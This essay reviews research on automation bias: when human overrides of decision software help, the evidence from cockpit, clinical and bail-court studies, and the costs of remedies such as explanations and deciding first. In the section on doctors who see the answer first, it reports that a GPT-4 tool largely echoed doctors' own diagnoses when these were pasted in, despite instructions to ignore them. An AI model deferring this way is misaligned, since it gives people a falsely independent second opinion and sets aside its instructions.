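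The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much we assume a rational person could have known. Guo and colleagues' main estimate assumes a lot, because it treats the recorded results as a complete guide to each case, even cases that occurred only once. They report that a stricter estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. Even so, some of what they call poor discrimination may be bad luck that no participant could have avoided.

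### When overriding pays

An agency that has to decide whether officers may override its software needs to know whether the overrides improve its decisions. Suppose the software proposes how much to pay each claimant, and let *a* be the share of cases in which it is right. The officer overrides a share *f* of right proposals, and is then wrong. She overrides a share *h* of wrong ones, and replaces them with the correct amount with probability *r*. Their joint accuracy is

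*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*hr*.

The first term covers right proposals that she leaves alone, and the second covers wrong ones that she corrects. With *a* = 0.85, *f* = 0.05, *h* = 0.30 and *r* = 0.80, the result is 0.8075 + 0.036 = 0.8435, slightly worse than the software's 0.85. In 10,000 claims, she corrects 360 errors and introduces 425.

This happens even though she is six times as likely to override a wrong proposal as a right one. Right proposals are so much more common that a small rate of mistaken overrides outweighs a much higher rate of justified ones. Overriding improves accuracy only if

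*f* < (1 − *a*)*hr* / *a*.

With these figures, *f* must be below about 4.2%. If the software improves to 99% and *h* and *r* stay the same, *f* must be below about 0.24%. The officer can then correct only 24 errors in 10,000 claims, so she must wrongly override fewer than 24 of the 9,900 right proposals. If she still overrides 5% of them, or 495, joint accuracy will fall to about 94.3%. Schoeffer and colleagues note that any override of a machine that is always right makes the result worse.

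Rewriting the inequality as *h*/*f* > *a*/((1 − *a*)*r*) shows how good the officer's reasons have to be. When the software is 85% accurate, a reason for overriding must turn up at least seven times as often with wrong proposals as with right ones. When it is 99% accurate, the reason must turn up about 124 times as often. A feeling that something is odd about a claim will rarely meet the higher standard, though a payslip showing a different wage might. The two rates also tend to move together. For example, when the AI system in *Beyond Recommender* (2024) played devil's advocate, people accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice.

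The agency may still want officers to read the files, since reading one introduces no errors unless the officer then makes a bad override. But reading takes time. At five minutes each, checking 10,000 claims takes about 833 hours. That is a little over two hours for each corrected error if the software is 85% accurate, and almost 35 hours if it is 99% accurate. The agency could probably find better uses for 35 hours, such as checking only the kinds of claim where the software tends to fail.

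Lee and See report a related argument about people who monitor automation. An operator who rarely checks a very reliable machine may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the small chance of a failure, so missing one doesn't by itself prove she was complacent. If she watched the machine constantly, she would catch slightly more failures but neglect her other work.

But even when checking every claim would be wasteful, the agency has to keep auditing a random sample to know whether the machine is still 99% accurate.

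The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. If following wrong advice instead does *k* times as much harm as overriding right advice, overriding reduces harm when *f* < *k*(1 − *a*)*hr*/*a*, so the limit on the rate of mistaken overrides is *k* times as high. If wrongly cutting an honest claimant's payment is five times as bad as overpaying someone, the officer may wrongly override up to about 21% of justified cuts when the software is 85% accurate. Her actual rate of 5% is well within that limit. At 99% accuracy the limit falls to about 1.2%, and she should go back to following the software unless she can become more selective.

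The same values make her more cautious about overriding the software when it proposes leaving a payment unchanged. A mistaken override cuts an honest claimant's money, while accepting a wrong proposal only costs the agency an overpayment, so *k* is one fifth. With an 85% accurate machine, she may then override fewer than 1% of correct proposals. A single rule for all overrides would therefore be too strict for cancelling cuts or too lenient for imposing them. An agency could instead let officers cancel a cut on fairly modest evidence but require strong evidence to impose one.

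### What appropriate reliance requires

Overriding the machine case by case is worthwhile only if the officer has information of her own, signs that the machine may be wrong, an easy way to check, feedback, time, and freedom to disagree.

She needs information that helps her tell whether this particular proposal is wrong. Without it, she will override right and wrong proposals equally often, so *h* equals *f*. With *r* at 0.80, overriding then helps only if the software is right less than about 44% of the time. An officer is in this position if she looks at the same few numbers as the software and reads them no better.

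A person reviewing a system's decision may have the relevant information in the file but nothing prompting her to look for it. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn, from random ones, which nobody can identify. If all the errors are random, people should always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the system. Matching reliance to reliability can therefore lead to the same full deference that defenders of mechanical prediction recommend.

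Designers can sometimes make errors easier to recognise by building a simpler machine. Lee and See distinguish "trustworthy" automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, whose abilities people can judge. Suppose a complex system is 90% accurate, but its errors are so hard to spot that the officer overrides 5% of right proposals and only 20% of wrong ones. If she finds the correct amount 80% of the time when she overrides a wrong proposal, joint accuracy is about 87%. A simpler system is only 87% accurate, but she knows how it tends to fail, so she overrides 1% of right proposals and 50% of wrong ones. Joint accuracy is then about 91%. These hypothetical figures show why an agency should compare how accurate officers are with each system instead of buying the system that is most accurate alone.

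Checking an answer also has to take less work than producing it. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze in *In Search of Verifiability*. Finding a path through a maze can take a long time, but if the machine draws one, a person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The person then needs to solve only the mazes that the machine got wrong. A benefits system could do something similar by showing the exact transfers it counted as income, with the claimant's notes beside them. A forecast that a defendant will commit another crime can't be checked this way. A list of the factors behind the forecast shows how the machine reached it, but nobody can compare the forecast with an event that hasn't happened.

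Checks may also work in only one direction. If the machine's path crosses a wall, the person knows that path is wrong but not whether another one exists. Likewise, an officer can confirm that one transfer was a loan without knowing whether the claimant has undeclared income elsewhere.

Feedback lets people discover which of their overrides were right. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 participants in which learning was a key step towards relying on AI advice appropriately. Offices often make such learning difficult. People who are overpaid rarely complain, so the officer hears about some of the bad flags she followed but seldom about the good ones she overrode, and she may conclude that overriding is safe. An officer who distrusts a system and stops using it also won't notice when it improves.

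She also needs time. Forty claims in an eight-hour day leave 12 minutes for each, including phone calls and typing. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can't check every claim, however well the agency trains her. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists time pressure among the influences on reliance and cites research that links harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. In some emergencies nobody has time for a useful check, and Lee and See accept that the machine should then have final authority.

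An override button alone does not make an officer free to disagree with the software. If her manager questions only overrides, she may recognise an error and still leave it. The agency's records would then show a low *h*, as though she had failed to notice. Better training would not fix this, because she already knows the proposal is wrong. The agency could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of all decisions, so that officers also have to justify following the software.

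### Whether the ideal asks too much

The obvious objection is that appropriate reliance requires knowledge people lack. If the officer could tell when the software was right, she would hardly need its advice. The standard definitions are open to this objection. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), for example, define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is more accurate than people, and not relying on it when it is inaccurate or, ideally, "whenever it is wrong". People may be able to learn where a system is usually better than they are, but nobody can recognise every individual error.

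People may not even know how their performance compares with the machine's. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that imitated their behaviour and performed exactly as well. If people misjudge a system that matches them, they can't be expected to estimate *f* and *h* accurately for software they have used for a month.

Checking often takes less knowledge than deciding, as with the maze or the word "loan" on the bank statement. When the officer can't check, she still meets Fok and Weld's standard if she follows a good strategy for claims of this kind.

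The agency can also work out the strategy for her. It can have officers decide a random sample of claims before they see the software's proposal, let them revise their decisions afterwards, and ask a separate team to establish the right answers. It would then know how often the software is right about each kind of claim and whether officers' overrides help. It might find that officers should always follow the software on wages and always read the statement when a flag concerns a transfer. An officer could apply that rule without estimating any probabilities.

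This answer works well for offices that handle many similar claims and have some way of finding out the truth. It is much weaker for rare decisions, because an agency that sees a kind of case twice a year will need decades to collect a useful sample. After each substantial update to the system, the agency also has to start measuring again while its officers are already using the new version.

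## Do people trust machines too much?

People could trust machines too much in two senses. They may follow wrong output that they could have recognised as wrong, or they may follow a machine more readily than an equally accurate person. Wiener's remark about the "presumed objectivity" of machines implies that people give machines special authority. But most experiments on automation bias do not compare a machine's advice with a person's, so they can show only how often people follow a machine's mistakes.

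### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes one of the best-known experiments, in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six.

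*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the evidence against each one was on the same screen.

In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues wrote that students without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events where the aid failed, but not of the task as a whole. Skitka's report for NASA, which evidently describes the same experiment, gives the average number of events that students handled correctly. The figure of "about 6" below is calculated from the others by subtraction.

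| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped the students on about eleven events and hurt them on about six. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being a net benefit once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but one missed engine warning could matter more than eleven missed map points.

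On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underestimated it and still made mistakes by following it, which supports Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. The students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Wiener would have expected this, but the students answered the questionnaire afterwards and may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

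Students working for course credit may have been careless, but professional pilots are less likely to have been. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had tested pilots of computerised aircraft a year earlier, in *Automation Bias* (1998). Aviation Today describes what appears to be the same experiment, a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco during which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

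The pilots knew the right policy and did not follow it. But accounts of the pilot research conflict. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives an omission rate of 55% and a commission rate of zero for a 1997 aviation study by Mosier's group. The commission rate can't have been zero if nearly every pilot shut down the engine, unless the two accounts describe different experiments.

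It is also hard to know what the pilots would have done with older equipment. But in another simulator study mentioned by Aviation Today, 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. On those figures, the automation accounts for much of the error but not all of it.

### How much of the error comes from the machine

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on the subject, focusing on healthcare. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, they covered 74 papers and concluded that automation bias appears to be "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields".

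Goddard's thesis is more cautious. She found very few studies designed to measure how wrong advice affects decisions, and she could pool only four that compared clinicians who received wrong computer output with clinicians who did not. Three concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten medication orders.

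Clinicians given the faulty output made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 cases (42%) for clinicians without it. Goddard calculated that the output raised the risk of error by 26%, with a plausible range of 11% to 44%. Counting only how often clinicians agreed with a wrong computer would have given a figure of 54%, even though they would have made nearly four-fifths of those errors without it. Many alarming figures about automation bias are counts of this kind.

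In four studies that recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw a decision system's advice, the doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. They generally made wrong answers right more often than the reverse. In one study, after consulting the system, doctors added the right diagnosis in 12% of cases and dropped it in 6%. In another, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians changed 7% of their answers from right to wrong.

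The highest rate, 11%, came from a study in which physicians looked up answers in electronic resources they had chosen themselves. This barely counts as automated advice, which suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is the ordinary risk of misunderstanding what one looks up.

Newer studies use machine learning or tell their participants that they do. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested grade attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

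Even the experts did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, but only five of the 27 radiologists were in the most experienced group. Nobody graded the images without a suggestion, so some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from AI advice weaker than the evidence that AI helps in narrow detection tasks, because the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

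In a study of knee scans, where the AI system was usually right, forty clinicians looked for torn ligaments, first alone and then with the system. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. That amounts to fewer than two scans in 100, while the AI system reduced total mistakes by about nine in 100. The mammography researchers, by contrast, planted errors in almost a third of the later images to see what people do when a machine is wrong. How often automation bias harms patients depends on how often the machine is wrong in practice.

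### Trained doctors and ChatGPT

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects people from a language model's mistakes. Their randomized trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to judge their output critically.

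Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases. Along with the usual medical sources, they could optionally consult diagnostic recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

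Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors, an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points.

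These averages probably understate the effect of a single error, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, doctors in the second group reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 90.5% in the other group. The errors would then have made them miss almost a third of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. That is a large loss, but they still got most of these cases right, sometimes only because they never consulted ChatGPT.

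The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune, but not whether it helped, because every participant had received it. Training helped somewhat in a later experiment by Skitka. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training.

Qazi and colleagues also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the 14 points are the difference between good advice and bad advice, and part of that difference may be the benefit of good advice. If doctors on their own would have scored 80%, the good advice would have added about 5 points and the bad advice would have taken away about 7.

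Other studies suggest that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its level without AI. The psychologists Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found the same in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave people short reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and let some of them consult a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In their first experiment, people with the chatbot scored about 25 points higher than people without it when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong.

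Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Paying people for right answers and telling them how they had done reduced it but did not remove it. The name may be too harsh, since by these figures people with the chatbot would get more answers right than people without it as long as the chatbot was right more than about 38% of the time. Someone who has found a chatbot reliable on simple puzzles has some reason not to rework each one. More worryingly, consulting the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them, so they would have been less likely to go back and check.

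### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made a more basic objection to the trial in Pakistan, which is that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who reads a confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague may also drop the right diagnosis. If so, the trial is evidence about bad advice in general, not about machines in particular.

An experiment could settle this by giving doctors identical recommendations under different labels. Some would read right or wrong advice from "an AI system", others would read the same text from "a specialist", and a fifth group would have no advice. Let R be a group's average score with right advice and W its score with wrong advice. The extra influence of the machine is then

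(R_AI − W_AI) − (R_specialist − W_specialist).

Suppose wrong advice lowers scores from 85% to 71% when doctors think it came from an AI system, and from 84% to 70% when they think it came from a specialist. Both drops are 14 points, so the formula gives zero, and Zwaan and her colleagues would be right. If the specialist's mistakes only lowered scores from 84% to 79%, the machine's extra influence would be 9 points. The researchers would also have to tell the doctors that the two sources had equally good records, because giving more weight to the better adviser is not a bias. The group without advice would show whether doctors do worse with wrong advice than with none.

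It makes little difference to the patient whether a machine or a colleague misled the doctor. Still, a practical reason to worry more about the machine is that one widely used model can give thousands of doctors the same wrong answer, while a mistaken specialist misleads only the people she advises. But the objection does matter for the claim that people defer to computers because they are computers. Researchers have tested that claim, mostly outside medicine, by changing the stated source of a piece of advice.

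### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) is the standard evidence that people trust machines too little. In five studies, participants chose whether their payment would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or on a human's, which in some studies were their own. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts before choosing were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

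Logg, Minson and Moore reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then saw advice and could revise. They moved further towards the same number if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This comparison is close to the control that the Pakistani trial lacked, and it supports the idea that machines have some extra influence. But the preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

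The two findings are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. The participants who turned against the algorithm in Dietvorst's studies had seen it make mistakes, while Logg's participants had not. The studies also posed different choices, and people can think an algorithm is better than a stranger but still prefer their own judgement to both.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied government decisions in three Dutch experiments. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew, using a numerical prediction for each teacher. Some believed that an algorithm had produced the predictions, and others believed that a human expert had. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* recounts that participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments. The civil servants who took part in the third were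 less likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

These results count against the idea that an official will follow a number because a computer produced it. They don't show that officials resist wrong advice, since people might be equally quick to follow the algorithm and the expert, and too quick in both cases.

### Following the advice that fits

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, which means following advice only when it matches a stereotype. In some versions of the task, the teacher with the lowest prediction had a traditionally Moroccan name. Participants in the second experiment followed the advice more often in those versions, whether they thought it came from an algorithm or from an expert.

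The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but untested. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from members of the public playing the part of officials.

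If real officials behave this way, an agency could easily fail to notice. Suppose the benefits software wrongly flags 100 claimants with foreign names and 100 others. An officer follows 90 of the flags in the first group and 50 in the second. An agency that looked only at her overall rate of 70% would not see the difference, and a general warning to trust the software less might lower both rates without narrowing the gap. The office's decisions would discriminate even if the software treated the two groups identically.

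### Doctors who gained nothing from a better machine

Some evidence suggests that people rely too little on language models. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would have done much better on this test by copying its answers. They may have distrusted the model or not known how to prompt it as well as the researchers did, so the result does not establish that they were averse to relying on it. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors generally defer to chatbots.

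*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers more contrary evidence, this time from clinics. It compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians had not directly adopted the chatbot's output, but that claim is too strong. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion as a physician would have, copying it would leave little trace in the notes. The comparison makes wholesale changes to medical practice unlikely, but it could miss a physician who copied the chatbot's occasional mistake.

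### What makes people follow or refuse

Dietvorst found that people are less willing to choose a machine after seeing it fail, but they may still act on its output. Skitka's students expected the aid to fail more often than it did, and followed most of its wrong instructions anyway. They had to make moment-to-moment decisions while steering with a joystick, whereas Dietvorst's participants could choose a forecaster at leisure. Checking a gauge every time a message appeared also took effort that preferring another forecaster did not.

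Workload should therefore matter, and Goddard's thesis describes studies in which people with heavier workloads relied more on a machine. One study found instead that harder trials improved performance, perhaps because they made people look more closely at the data. A difficult case may encourage an officer to check the machine's output if she has time, but she probably won't check if she has forty such cases in a day.

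Expertise helps people resist bad advice, but it can also lead them to reject advice that would have helped. The experienced radiologists resisted wrong grades better than their junior colleagues, while Logg's professional forecasters lost accuracy by giving an algorithm too little weight. Goddard cites research in which physicians accepted a machine's advice more readily when they were less confident in their own diagnosis, which is sensible if they also tend to be less accurate in those cases. She also notes that inexperienced users sometimes gain the most from a machine, so an agency that withheld it from junior staff to protect them from automation bias might make their decisions worse.

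Mistakes are easier to detect in some tasks than in others, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. Presentation also matters. Goddard reports that wrong advice did more damage when the screen displayed it prominently. Goddard also reports that one study of imperfect aids suggested people make fewer such errors when an aid describes the situation than when it tells them what to do. A red label above a button that stops the payment is prominent and comes close to telling people what to do.

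It also matters whether people make up their minds before they see the advice. Someone who has already written down an answer can compare it with the machine's, and has to change her mind to follow the machine. That should reduce over-reliance, but it can also make her cling to a wrong first guess. Logg's participants made their own estimates first and still moved further towards an algorithm's advice than towards other people's, so answering first does not entirely remove the machine's extra influence.

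The benefits officer sees the label before she opens the file, has twelve minutes for each claim, and seldom learns which of her decisions were wrong. The experiments suggest that she will follow too many incorrect flags under those conditions. An experienced colleague estimates each claimant's income before looking at the software's figure, and remembers the week when the software counted every loan as a wage. That colleague is more likely to reject correct flags.

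## Does a human check catch the machine's errors?

Agencies that buy decision software usually promise that a person will check its output, and the law sometimes requires this check. The check reduces errors only if the person corrects more than she introduces. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing how well people alone, the machine alone, and the two together do the same task.

### Together and apart

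Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result falls at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one working alone.

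The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

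Agencies usually automate a decision because the software is better at it than their staff, and in those cases staff corrections tend to make the results worse. A human check helps most when the staff are better than the software, but an agency has the least reason to buy the software in that case.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations because it picks the higher of two measured scores after the experiment, and part of that score's lead may be luck. The losses also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

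But better machines have not removed the problem. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents search for experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the results. The agents found 420 suitable papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

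Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments might explain the result. A benefits agency could try this by having the software add up the transfers and the officer telephone the claimant about any unexplained ones. The officer would then be contributing information instead of checking the software's results.

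### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Bail judges have more experience and more at stake than laboratory volunteers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where an algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges saw the recommendation and could override it. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones.

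A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 defendants in 100, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they used differences between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. This required some extrapolation, though several methods of extrapolating gave similar answers.

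The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The usual defence, that judges were pursuing other goals, is weaker here than in the New York study because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

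The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and the defendants involved looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified these judges by counting overrides. They also had much the same experience and politics, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay, none of which the algorithm considered. The less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, while the better judges did not.

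The better judges had, in Meehl's terms, learned to recognise broken legs. Their success shows that a human check can work in a real court, but not how an agency can set up one that works. One option is to let only the best reviewers override the machine, and Angelova and colleagues do suggest constraining the least skilled, but finding the best takes a lot of data. Suppose a benefits agency has 50 officers who each override 100 flags a year, choosing at random, so that half of their overrides are right on average. About one of the 50 will still get more than 60 right in a given year, and the agency could mistake her luck for skill.

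Public pressure also does not make up for a lack of skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed many more recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct barely changed, so the judges had deferred more without getting better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes.

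### Doctors who see the answer first

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4, perhaps because they did not know how to question it. Some of the same researchers therefore wrote instructions that made GPT-4 compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this version in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) with 70 American doctors, who had an hour for up to six written cases.

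Twenty-seven of the doctors saw the AI's opinion first. The other 43 wrote down their own answers, using ordinary medical references, before they saw the AI's. Those initial answers scored 75% on average. After seeing the AI's opinion, the same doctors scored 82%, while the doctors who saw it first scored 85%. The paper's figures for the AI alone range from 87% to 90%.

The new design helped doctors much more than the plain chatbot had, but they still did no better than the AI alone. The three-point difference between seeing the AI's opinion first and seeing it second could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

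This is surprising if an independent first judgement is supposed to protect people from the machine's errors. The most likely reason is that the AI was usually right, so anything that made doctors stick to their own answers lowered their scores. Among the doctors who answered first, the AI's opinion improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. Written cases with invented consequences cannot show how serious that 8% would be in a hospital.

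The researchers also noticed that the AI was deferring to the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, they compared the doctors' initial diagnoses with the AI's list. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI had gone first, and in 48% when doctors had pasted in their own answers along with the case, even though the instructions told the AI to disregard them. A second opinion is weaker evidence than it appears if whoever gives it has seen the first. If the benefits officer types "I think this is fraud" and then asks a language model to assess the file, its agreement may do little more than repeat the officer's opinion.

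Checking an AI system also takes time, which may cancel out the time the system saves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies that timed clinicians with and without a language model. Clinicians with the model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, but the uncertainty ranges from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower.

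### What the remedies cost

Designers have tried to make human checks work better by explaining the machine's answers, making people think before they see those answers, and warning them when an answer looks doubtful. Each method can reduce over-reliance, but it also takes people more time or effort, or leads them to reject good advice.

Explanations do not reliably help people catch the software's errors, though they seem the most natural remedy because an officer who can see the reasoning should be able to find the flaw in it. When Bansal and colleagues set law school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their results. A fluent argument for a wrong answer makes people who can't fault it more convinced of that answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to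 how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that came with explanations, but only in comparison with people who had no AI.

Explanations may need to be paired with feedback on which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical participant had one session, no practice, about 30 cases and no feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, but when they got both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better.

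That last figure is weak evidence because it comes from 24 results, its plausible range includes zero, and no experiment in the collection gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. Still, it is plausible that feedback helps. An officer who has learned that "irregular income" in the software's explanations usually turns out to be a loan can use the explanation to catch the next mistake, whereas a newcomer would find the same phrase persuasive. To provide this feedback, the agency has to establish the right answer in many cases and tell the officers.

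In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion and an explanation straight away. They also liked these designs less, and gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't, although the second group presumably needed more help.

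The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that deciding first also takes longer. The doctors who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the rest. That difference could be due to chance, but when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and was unlikely to be due to chance. For an officer with forty claims a day, an extra minute and a half on each adds up to an hour. The two studies are compatible, because Buçinca and her colleagues counted how often people followed wrong advice, while the doctors' scores also reflect the right advice they failed to take. Deciding first is a good precaution only when the machine is often wrong.

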